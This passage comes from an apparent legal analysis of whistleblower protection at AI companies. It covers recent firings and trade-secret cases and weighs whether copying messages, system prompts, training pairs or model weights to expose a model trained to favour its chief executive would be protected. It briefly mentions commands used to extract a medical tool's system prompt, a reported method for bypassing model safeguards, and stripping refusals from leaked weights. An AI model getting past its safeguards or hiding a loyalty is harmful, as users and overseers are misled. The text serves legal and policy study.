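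He also believed the company had other reasons for firing him. *OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, summarises the interview and mentions that he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He had also written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with board members. By his account, OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. thezvi noted that the company had not responded more than a week after the interview. In July it told *The New York Times* that the security concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

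If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the law treats the memo and the document differently. The memo was an internal report, which California Labor Code § 1102.5 can protect, but the section requires a violation of law, and poor security may not be one. The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably have covered the memo, because that bill protects reports of some security lapses. Neither the statute nor the bill protects sending a document to outside researchers. An employer that dislikes an internal report therefore has a reason to look for an external disclosure, and a researcher who routinely shares drafts will probably have made one.

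He lost his job even after removing the parts he considered sensitive, because OpenAI disagreed about which parts were sensitive. The engineer would face the same problem if she cut the technical details from the executive's messages and showed the rest to a friend at another laboratory.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

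OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". In a longer statement on 9 October, it said that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It has not publicly identified the information, the policies or the recipients.

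The researchers had given their side on 8 October, in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in separate posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in a meeting, but never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

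Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), she says that OpenAI gave her access to the account for recruiting, and that the IT department didn't remove it when she asked them to after she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes". All three researchers also deny leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on concerns about monitoring OpenAI's newest model.

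The two sides may contradict each other less than they appear to. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. OpenAI could accept that and still object to how they obtained or stored it, or the two sides could disagree about what was confidential. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that Bloomberg reported some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company has a plausible trade secret in at least part of it, because a competitor could use a technical design more easily than a description of a safety problem. But no outside body is known to have examined the evidence.

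*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new allegation about why OpenAI fired three researchers. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood had joined METR in a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices, so some of the chats may have been about work that OpenAI had invited Redwood to do. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November, but the letter was not a subpoena, and OpenAI could decline.

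No lawsuit by any of the three appears to have become public by early December. That is only weak evidence that they won't sue, because lawyers often negotiate for months before filing a claim.

A whistleblower should probably avoid disappearing messages, even though many security-conscious people use them by default. The whistleblower may have to prove who received the secret and why, as Pircio could with his lawyer's letter. In 2025, missing Signal messages helped end a software engineer's retaliation suit.

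### Telling an evaluator instead of an official

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, commented on the dismissals before the researchers had given their account. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that California law does not protect whistleblowers who tell private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He did not say whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

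Bullock's reading of the current law looks correct, and the DTSA immunity does not list evaluators either. Whether the law should stay that way is more debatable. The worry that competitors could collect secrets through private groups is weak when the company has chosen the evaluator and bound it to confidentiality. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI fired him over how he spoke to an investigator the company had brought in. California already protects reports to a colleague who has authority to investigate, and legislators could extend that protection to reports to an outside firm doing the same work without protecting leaks to anyone else.

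A company would reply that it gives evaluators access on agreed terms, as OpenAI did with METR. An employee who privately gives an evaluator more than the agreement allows takes away the company's control over what it shares, and the company might then refuse evaluators any access. The researchers similarly feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors less access. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

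Anyone with evidence about OpenAI's safety incidents could also have gone to an official. Around the time of the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and model risks, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry concerns hidden loyalties, but the commission enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, so it would be a natural place for the engineer to take her evidence if her company had advertised its model as impartial.

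The dispute over Wang's access to the email account matters to the engineer because the executive's messages are her best evidence of intent. Under *Van Buren*, an employee whose company gave her access to a mailbox has a strong defense against a federal hacking charge, even if she opens a message she did not need. Wang still lost her job, and by her account neither the company's permission nor her quick admission made a difference. The engineer is in a somewhat better position because reading messages about the training files is part of her work. She would lose that advantage if she searched the executive's other messages for more evidence.

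### Linwei Ding and Google's AI files

The US government prosecuted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for conduct that began as a whistleblower's might, with copying confidential files. *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (China Money Network, 2026) describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI files from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by replicating and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

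A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

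Ding differs from a whistleblower in what he planned to do with the files. His pitches to investors were good evidence of the intended economic benefit that the theft offence requires, and an engineer who only gives a few messages to her lawyer has made no such pitch. The number of pages does not distinguish them, because the employee in *Christian v. Lannett* had more than ten times as many as Ding and won on the immunity. Copying files shortly before leaving doesn't either, because Cafasso and Deltour did the same.

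The espionage ruling is less reassuring for someone who wants to report to a foreign regulator. Ding dealt mostly with companies, and his link to the Chinese state was fairly loose. Prosecutors pointed, for example, to his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. An engineer who sent preference pairs to the EU's AI Office would have a direct link to a public authority abroad.

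### Two civil cases between competitors

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, in a federal court in California. According to its complaint, Li copied confidential files about Grok to a personal device that July, around the time he sold about $7 million of xAI stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI also alleged that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and that he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. Within a week of the complaint, Judge Rita Lin issued an emergency order that temporarily restricted his work on generative AI at OpenAI. The order did not decide whether he had misappropriated anything.

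xAI's separate case against OpenAI failed, but a company can have a usable claim against the person who took its files even if it can't show that anyone else used them. That matters to a whistleblower, whose lawyer or regulator has no commercial use for a preference pair.

If a judge quickly orders the engineer to return or delete her copies, she could lose her evidence before an official has seen it, while she is still explaining why she took it. In the Unum case, the judge at least had the papers delivered to the court. The engineer would also do well not to change file names or logs, because hiding the copying, even as a precaution against a hostile employer, makes her look like the defendant in xAI's complaint.

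The OpenEvidence suit over a system prompt ended without a ruling, so it is mainly useful as an example of how a company would plead such a claim. OpenEvidence accused Pathway's co-founder of using someone else's health professional credentials to enter its medical tool, then typing commands designed to make the model print its instructions. It alleged that he did this to help a competing product. The federal statute lists misrepresentation as one of the "improper means", so the company did not have to rely on the extraction alone. An employee who opens the prompt with her own account and shows it to an official differs from him in how she got it, why she wanted it and who received it.

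As far as the public record shows, Ding, Li and Pathway did not claim to have taken anything in order to report a violation of law, so these cases do not show how a judge would apply the immunity to AI files. A suitable case may take a long time to appear, because employers and employees usually settle their disputes or take them to private arbitration, and settlements often require both sides to keep quiet. Whistleblowers with the best proof may be the least likely to produce a ruling that others can use, because a company whose model had a hidden loyalty would have an extra reason to settle, since a trial would draw attention to the evidence.

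### Retaliation in 30 earlier cases

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns across 30 whistleblower cases. They drew the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

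Between 57 and 67 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because some facts are missing. Seventeen certainly suffered it, and three more may have. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 per cent, followed by unjust dismissal at 20 to 30 per cent. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

We cannot estimate the engineer's risk of retaliation from these figures. The sample includes only famous cases in which the report succeeded. The rate could be too high, because retaliation makes a story more newsworthy, or too low, because the lists leave out people whose employers fired them quietly before anyone heard of them. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and 43 per cent involve government bodies. The sample is so small that, even if it were representative, 17 cases out of 30 would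 fit a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73 per cent. The figures also combine people who copied documents with people who only described what they had seen.

The sample is especially poor evidence of how much trade secret law deters people, because all 30 people in it came forward. At least five of them feared legal consequences, and at least 13 feared retaliation. The sample could not include an employee who read her nondisclosure agreement and decided to say nothing.

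At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, yet at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. These mixed motives support Judge Calabrese's refusal to read "solely" in the DTSA immunity as requiring pure motives.

Beri and Baker also found that whistleblowers tend to move from internal to external reporting. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent made their last one outside it. In the United States, an engineer whose manager ignores her may still be protected if she then goes to the attorney general, but probably not if she takes the same evidence to an evaluator or a newspaper.

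## Whether copying messages, prompts, training data or checkpoints is protected

American and EU law would probably protect the engineer if she copied the executive's messages or the 600 preference pairs and gave them only to her lawyer, who then passed them to a government agency. Copying the system prompt is nearly as safe, provided that something in it bears on the bias. She would probably lose part of that protection if she copied the full dataset, and she would lose most of it if she copied the checkpoint. No known ruling involves a whistleblower who copied any of these AI files, so these answers are all inferred from cases about emails, expense records and personnel files.

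The answers also depend on facts the case has left open. Suppose the company advertised its model as even-handed about public figures, so the engineer suspects a breach of consumer protection law. She opens the files with her own account, copies them in one day and takes the copies to her lawyer the same week. The lawyer sends the copies in confidence to the Federal Trade Commission or California's attorney general. In the European version, she works in Dublin and reports to an Irish authority. If the company had promised nothing about its model, most of the American answers would be worse for her, because the DTSA immunity and California Labor Code § 1102.5 both require a suspected violation of law.

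Each prediction below has a confidence level. High means a ruling the other way would be surprising. Moderate means the better arguments support the prediction, but a judge could reasonably reject them. Low means the prediction is not much better than a guess.

### From six kilobytes to two terabytes

A checkpoint stores one number for each weight. If the model has one trillion weights and the company stores each in two bytes, the file takes up

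1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes,

or two terabytes. A two-page system prompt has about 6,000 characters and takes up about six kilobytes, so the checkpoint is more than 300 million times as large.

The training data falls in between. If a question and its two answers take up three kilobytes, the 600 pairs come to 1.8 megabytes and the full dataset to six gigabytes, a little over half of what Mary Cafasso copied from General Dynamics. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the engineer could copy the dataset in under a minute and the checkpoint in about four and a half hours.

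The size of a file limits how well the whistleblower can check it before handing it over, though judges don't decide these cases by size. At one minute per pair, she could read all 600 pairs in ten hours, but two million would take more than 16 years of full-time work. If she takes only the 600, she can swear that she read everything she copied and explain why she needed it.

### The approving messages

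The whistleblower has a stronger legal case for copying the messages than for copying prompts, training data or checkpoints. The messages bear directly on who ordered the bias, and if she selects them one at a time, she will take little else. She reads them as part of her work, and a leak would do little more than embarrass the executive.

Some messages will mix evidence with technical detail. An executive might approve the pairs and, in the same sentence, tell the team to give them the extra weighting that worked in an earlier training run. That weighting could well be a trade secret. The whistleblower can still give the whole message to her lawyer, who can decide whether the agency needs to see the part about the weighting.

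Under US trade secret law, the immunity should cover the disclosure (high confidence) and probably also covers the copying (moderate confidence). Judge Calabrese's reasoning in the FirstEnergy case supports the whistleblower, as does the separate argument that an order to bias a model is not a trade secret. That argument also helps if the company fires her, because § 1102.5 excludes only policies and actions that protect trade secrets.

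The tests for copying also favour the whistleblower (moderate confidence). Kathleen Niswander lost because her files were not evidence of what she alleged, whereas these messages plainly are evidence of what the whistleblower alleges. An American judge considering the NDA would ask much the same question as in a retaliation case, which is why she reasonably needed the file, so the two issues should usually be decided the same way. Her position would be stronger still in Ireland, because the Whistleblower Directive expressly covers copying (high confidence).

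She would weaken all of this by scrolling through the executive's other correspondence. Wilentz's *What Can Employers Do About Document Theft?* (2018) notes that snooping counts in the employer's favour under Quinlan, and this would be the digital version of it.

### Messages that involve lawyers

Legal privilege covers requests for legal advice and the answers to them, so a business order does not normally become privileged because the sender copied in a lawyer. If the executive told five engineers to use the 600 pairs and copied in the general counsel, the message is probably not privileged. If the executive asked the general counsel alone whether the company had to tell users, that question is almost certainly privileged. But it would be the better evidence for the engineer, because it shows the executive was thinking about concealment.

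A court can set privilege aside when a client used a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud, but a judge has to make that decision. An employee who copies a privileged message does so without that ruling. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed judges to read disputed communications in private once someone had shown a reasonable basis for suspecting that the communications would reveal such misuse. The Ohio Supreme Court required a similar process in a 2026 insurance dispute. According to Court News Ohio's *Judge Must Review Documents in Insurance Dispute Before Releasing Them* (2026), the trial judge first had to decide whether the plaintiffs had made an initial showing of bad faith, and which documents, if any, the other side had to disclose.

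The DTSA immunity doesn't help a whistleblower who copies privileged messages, since privilege is not part of trade secret law. Her lawyer is also at risk, because a judge can remove a lawyer who has read the other side's privileged messages. She would do better to leave such a message where it is and tell her lawyer its date and participants, without describing the advice.

### The system prompt

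The prompt is very short, but it could be too irrelevant to justify copying. Her model learned its bias from preference pairs, so the prompt may not mention the chief executive. Copying it would then only help rule out an instruction as the cause, and a judge might find that a weak reason. If the prompt does tell the model to avoid criticising the chief executive, the instruction is part of the manipulation and she has a strong reason to copy it.

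The rest of the two pages will be unrelated, probably telling the model how to use its tools, what to refuse and what tone to take. A leak could help people get around some safeguards, although the company could rewrite the text within hours. If she copied only the line about the chief executive, the company would say that she had removed the context. Copying the whole document is easy to defend because it is only two pages long.

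Much of a prompt is also routine, which might matter if the company claimed a large loss. FordHarrison's *Appellate Decision Teaches New Jersey Employees How to Remove Confidential Documents* describes how the bank Spencer sued a former employee, McGrover, partly under New Jersey's trade secrets act, and lost. Of the 40 documents he took, 38 were generic forms, and the other two were neither confidential nor used after he left. The appeals court relied on the Quinlan standard in finding that he had not breached his duty of loyalty, so the Quinlan factors can help an employee outside discrimination law. The comparison is limited because a prompt made of ordinary instructions may still have wording that nobody outside the company knows.

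If the prompt contains a relevant instruction, both US and EU law would probably protect her for copying it (moderate confidence). If it doesn't, it is unclear whether she would satisfy the US copying tests or the directive's requirement that she reasonably believe the information necessary. Relevance matters less for the immunity, because its text concerns her purpose and her recipient, but a judge could still take an irrelevant document as a sign of some other purpose.

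Some companies publish their prompts, as xAI promised to do. Published text is no longer secret, so the company could claim trade secret protection only for instructions it left out, which would be the ones worth reporting for a whistleblower.

### The 600 preference pairs

Each pair is part of the conduct she would report. The executive ordered only these 600, so the order sets a natural limit on what she copies. If she took only 60, the company could more easily say that she had chosen the worst ones, even though taking fewer would look more restrained.

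The pairs reveal some of the company's methods, such as how its staff phrase questions and how strongly they rate one answer above another, so they are more plausible trade secrets than the messages. A leak would still do limited harm, because a rival could not build a better model from 600 examples about one executive, and those examples reveal little about the other 1,999,400 pairs.

The immunity very likely covers giving the pairs to her lawyer, and probably covers copying them. The tests for copying and the analysis of the NDA should lead to the same result.

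In California, the trade secret exclusion in § 1102.5(g) gives the company its best argument for firing her over the pairs. Her reading of the exclusion is better than the company's, but the text doesn't compel it, and confidence is low that she would keep her job or get it back. The Whistleblower Directive has no such exclusion, and confidence is high that it protects her if the false advertising breaches consumer law.

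### The full dataset

The engineer has a good reason to want more than the 600 pairs, since the company may say that the others are fair, but that reason covers only the pairs about the chief executive. If a search at work finds 4,000 of those, she could copy them and leave more than 99 per cent of the dataset alone, so it would be hard to explain why she needed the rest.

Niswander's claim files are the closest comparison. Her employer had three policies that expressly barred disclosing confidential information, according to Ohio Employer Law Blog (2008). An AI company will have such policies too. A judge applying the copying tests would probably not protect the engineer for copying the full dataset (moderate confidence), and would probably enforce the NDA at least for the irrelevant part.

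It is less clear whether the immunity applies. Section 1833(b) doesn't limit how much a person may disclose, so a confidential disclosure of all two million pairs could qualify. The company would argue, as Argos did, that disclosing so much unrelated material shows another purpose, and a judge would probably let the case go to discovery. It is hard to predict with confidence who would win after that.

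In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive would protect the whistleblower for copying the relevant pairs but probably not the others, because she could have found the relevant ones by searching for the chief executive's name. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate to high.

Unlike the messages or the prompt, the dataset may include real conversations in which users described an illness or a divorce. The United States has no general federal privacy statute that settles whether a whistleblower may copy them, so judges weigh the intrusion along with the other factors. It does not necessarily defeat her case. Joyce Quinlan won even though her documents, according to *Court employer records okay sometimes*, included salary records and Social Security numbers. But Quinlan could know whose records she had, while someone who copies two million pairs in under a minute does not know whose conversations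 they contain.

European data protection law is stricter. The engineer could become legally responsible for users' conversations if she kept them on a private drive, and she would need a lawful ground for holding them. The defence in Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive also covers breaches of data protection rules, subject to the same necessity condition. Article 17 bars the authority from collecting personal data that are manifestly irrelevant to a report and requires it to delete any it receives by accident. If she sent the full dataset, the authority would have to delete much of it before it could begin.

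Training data often includes text that belongs to publishers, authors or users, and the company probably owns the training pairs its employees wrote. The DTSA immunity would not stop a copyright claim, though copyright is a smaller problem than it first appears. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists copyright alongside trade secrecy as a possible obstacle to disclosure about AI, and for that reason suggests whistleblowing as an appropriate avenue.

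American fair use doctrine should protect a copy that a whistleblower makes only as evidence, because the copy does not replace a sale of the work. In *Bond v. Blum* (2003), a federal appeals court held that lawyers could use an entire unpublished manuscript as evidence in a child custody case. The reasoning fits a confidential report to an agency fairly well, even though such a report is not a court case. Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive is more explicit because it also names breach of copyright. Putting the dataset online would be different, because anyone could then read the protected text or train on it.

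### The checkpoint

Almost everything in a checkpoint is irrelevant to the allegation. The same weights let the model translate Polish, write software and answer questions about the chief executive, and nobody can cut out the part that holds the bias. But if the company trained the bias into an adapter, a small separate set of weights that it attaches to the main model, the engineer could copy only the adapter, which would be useless to a rival without the rest of the model. Most of the analysis here assumes that there is no such adapter.

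The checkpoint is also the company's most valuable asset, so the company has good reason to guard it more closely than almost anything else. Such protection counts against a whistleblower who copies it, even under Quinlan, the test most favourable to employees. The Employer Handbook's *Can employees use your confidential documents to prove discrimination?* explains that the test favours an employee who uses a document left lying around, but weighs against one who uses confidential information that the employer has taken care to protect.

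Leaked model weights could harm people outside the dispute. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and cut off abusive users, but someone who holds the weights can remove those controls and train the model to stop refusing. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public. A court can order the whistleblower to return a drive containing the weights, but it can't recall copies that strangers have made. A judge could reasonably see one stolen laptop containing the weights as more dangerous than the bias she wanted to expose.

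Her best counter-argument is that only the weights allow truly independent testing. People testing the public model depend on the company to show them the real one, and the company can change it at any time. A tester with a copy can repeat the same questions next year, examine the network's internals and catch a company that swaps its answers. Hattingh similarly writes that a high-level description in a safety disclosure may not convey the risk a model poses, and that outsiders sometimes need "deep access" to databases or model weights.

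That is a stronger argument for letting somebody outside the company test the weights than for letting an employee take them home. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that weights would typically require a computing cluster, not a personal computer. Just holding two terabytes of weights in memory takes at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each, which her lawyer will not have. To test the checkpoint, the lawyer would have to send it to a technical firm or load it onto rented machines, and the company would call each step another disclosure or an unlawful use. Even under that paper's proposals for having AI companies' staff report treaty violations, employees might be allowed to disclose only a very small amount of information.

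The copying tests very probably would not protect her, and the NDA would probably bind her. The text of the immunity is slightly more favorable, because it doesn't exclude a trade secret for being large or dangerous. A court might hold her immune for giving the checkpoint to her lawyer and still let the company sue over the copying. Only moderate confidence seems justified that she would lose on the copying, because Calabrese's reasoning contains no limit on size and another judge might follow it.

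EU law is slightly better for a whistleblower who copied the weights, but her position is still poor. She could argue that she reasonably believed the weights were necessary, and the Whistleblower Directive makes no exception for especially valuable files. That belief would be harder to defend if an authority could ask the company for access, or if she already had the messages and pairs. The value of the weights would also count against her under the Trade Secrets Directive. She would probably lose, though this is a moderate-confidence judgment.

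The whistleblower's case would be strongest if deletion was imminent, she could not reach any official in time, and she sent the copy on an encrypted drive straight to her lawyer. A judge might accept that as an emergency, but she would be unwise to count on it.

### Export controls on weights

Older guidance on this subject can mislead because it may describe an export control on model weights that has since been repealed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later it announced that it was abandoning the rule, which it never enforced. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, effective 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU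 Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed 4E091.

At the end of 2026, that control on weights is gone, but the government can still restrict a particular company's model by letter. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to any foreign person, including its foreign employees. Public reports linked the order to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards and reaching abilities such as writing working exploit code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Miller reported on 30 June that the department had withdrawn the limits (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

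The engineer might not know about such a letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a tool for notifying a specific company confidentially. It is unclear whether a letter addressed to the company would bind an employee who had never seen it. She should let her lawyer find out before she transfers the checkpoint.

She can export a file without sending it abroad, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If a letter covered her company's model and her lawyer hired a French expert working in San Francisco on a visa, giving the expert the weights could require a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export control, and according to the Harvard essay, access to them is probably a release. The other side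 could argue that the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't read, and that weights are no easier to read. No court has settled the question.

A restriction on a model would not obviously cover a message, a prompt or a few hundred training examples, which gives the whistleblower another reason to choose those files over the checkpoint.

### How the recipient changes the answer

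In the United States, her own lawyer is the safest first recipient for every file except privileged messages, and an official can receive the same files. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a clear reporting process can serve accountability while managing the risks to trade secrets and security. She or her lawyer should ask the agency how it wants to receive the pairs before sending anything. An ordinary complaint form may be fine for a two-page prompt, but it is not suitable for model weights.

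An outside evaluator could make the best use of the pairs and the checkpoint, but the engineer's lawyer should hire the evaluator, and that route is untested. If the engineer contacts the evaluator herself, she very probably has no immunity for any of the five files. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive probably wouldn't cover that disclosure, because an evaluator is neither an authority nor the public. She could still raise Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive, with moderate prospects for the messages or the pairs and poor prospects for the checkpoint.

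If she gave the messages to a journalist, she would probably be liable or lose her job in the United States (high confidence). In the EU, she would have a good defence if she had gone to an authority first and it had failed to act. Publishing the 600 pairs would be harder to justify in the EU, because readers could understand the story from a few examples.

Almost no reading of either system would protect a whistleblower who gave a journalist the checkpoint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, so a newspaper that posted the file could not count on the constitutional protection it has for publishing an executive's emails.

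### The answers by file and legal regime

The table assumes that the manipulation involved false advertising, that the whistleblower promptly gave the copies to a lawyer and then to an official, and that none of the messages were privileged. The confidence in each prediction is in brackets. The column on US trade secret law is about the copying, because the immunity covers disclosure more clearly than copying.

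| File | US trade secret law | US copying tests | NDA in the US | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving messages | Probably protected (moderate) | Probably protected (moderate) | Probably unenforceable (moderate) | Protected (high) |
| System prompt with a relevant instruction | Probably protected (moderate) | Probably protected (moderate) | Probably unenforceable (moderate) | Probably protected (moderate) |
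| System prompt without one | Perhaps protected (low) | Unclear (low) | Unclear (low) | Unclear (low) |
| The 600 pairs | Probably protected (moderate) | Probably protected (moderate), but low confidence under California's § 1102.5 | Probably unenforceable (moderate) | Protected (high) |
| Full dataset | Unclear (low) | Probably unprotected (moderate) | Probably enforceable for the irrelevant part (moderate) | Protected only for the relevant pairs (moderate to high) |
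| Checkpoint | Probably unprotected (moderate) | Unprotected (high) | Enforceable (high) | Probably unprotected (moderate) |

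## Ways to prove manipulation without keeping a copy

The engineer would probably have little protection if she copied the full dataset or the checkpoint, but an investigator may need both. She can leave them at the company if someone with legal power knows what to demand and can check that the company has produced the right files. Methods that don't require a copy also matter if she does copy something, because some judges ask whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking company policy. But nearly all of these methods depend on an authority that is willing to act, and most fail if the company destroys the files first.

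### A sworn statement that identifies the files

In the United States, a witness can sign a written declaration under penalty of perjury. The engineer's declaration would identify the evidence without reproducing it. It might name the executive who ordered the 600 pairs in a message on 3 March, give the pairs' folder and file name, name the colleague who added them to the training data on 9 March, and state that she read them all at work. An agency can use each of these details to demand evidence.

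A company can truthfully answer a vague request by saying it found nothing, or it may say it has no way to search. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 *The New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other outlets suing OpenAI over copyright asked a judge to penalise the company for hiding evidence. In their filing, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of a two-year effort to hide its ability to search its training data and output logs for their articles. They say the ability came to light only when they questioned an OpenAI witness under oath for the second time. OpenAI has described its limits on sharing ChatGPT logs as a way to protect users' privacy, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge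 a judge to sanction OpenAI*. If the outlets are right, one employee who could name the search tool might have saved them much of those two years.

The engineer has to record such details while she still has access, since her employer can lock her out the day it fires her. Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence* recommends taking dated notes as events happen, and quotes the lawyer Stephen Kohn's advice to list in detail, while still employed, what investigators should subpoena. It also quotes the lawyer Mary Inman, who says that notes an employee takes at her attorney's direction are arguably protected, while notes she takes to do her job probably are not.

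A declaration can disclose a trade secret, for example if it explains how the company weights its preference pairs. The engineer can usually leave the technique out, because the agency only needs to know where to look. A bigger weakness is that the declaration is one person's word. The executive can swear the opposite, and nobody can tell who is lying until someone obtains the message. If only six people received that message, the company will have a short list of suspects once it sees the declaration.

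### Demanding the files

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or to testify. Many agencies can use one to demand files before suing anyone. The engineer would generally have to sue first, and could then ask only for material relevant to her claim.

These demands can reach very private material. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of its president's journal and 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A judge can likewise order a company to produce an executive's messages. But the newspapers' case began in 2023, more than two years before that order. An agency may move faster if it thinks the complaint is worth pursuing, though it has to weigh a chatbot's bias toward its maker's boss against fraud and data breaches.

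Investigators can also seek evidence from other companies. The engineer's declaration can name any cloud provider that rents storage to her employer, or any contractor hired to write the pairs, so investigators have somewhere else to look if her employer says the files are gone.

### Whether the files will still exist

In American civil cases, the duty to keep evidence begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what a judge can do if a party loses electronic evidence. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), the judge must first find that the party should have kept the information in anticipation of a lawsuit, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that further discovery can't restore or replace it.

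The penalty depends on why the party lost the evidence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, explains that if the loss harmed the other side, the judge can repair the harm, for example by treating a disputed fact as established. The harshest penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge can then tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party.

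None of this applies to files that a company deletes before it has reason to expect a lawsuit. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Stein (2026) describes how OpenAI built two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, from pirated books that an employee had downloaded in 2018, then deleted both datasets in mid-2022. OpenAI says nobody had sued it by then. It later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors suing it, who say these versions are incomplete.

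An OpenAI lawyer testified about who took part in the decision to delete and when they made it, but the company claimed legal privilege over its lawyers' advice on the deletion. Judge Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had lost the privilege. Stein reversed that ruling in February 2026 but found that OpenAI's lawyers had improperly stopped the witness from answering one question about unprivileged facts. In the engineer's case, testimony might similarly establish that someone deleted the 600 pairs on a certain day, but not why.

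The whistleblower's lawyer can send the company a preservation demand, a letter that lists the files to keep and says a lawsuit is likely. The company then can't easily claim that it didn't foresee one, but the letter also alerts whoever ordered the bias. A confidential report to an agency doesn't alert that person, but the company may have no reason to expect a lawsuit and may keep deleting old files on its normal schedule. The agency can reduce this risk by sending its own demand soon after it receives the report, without revealing the whistleblower's identity.

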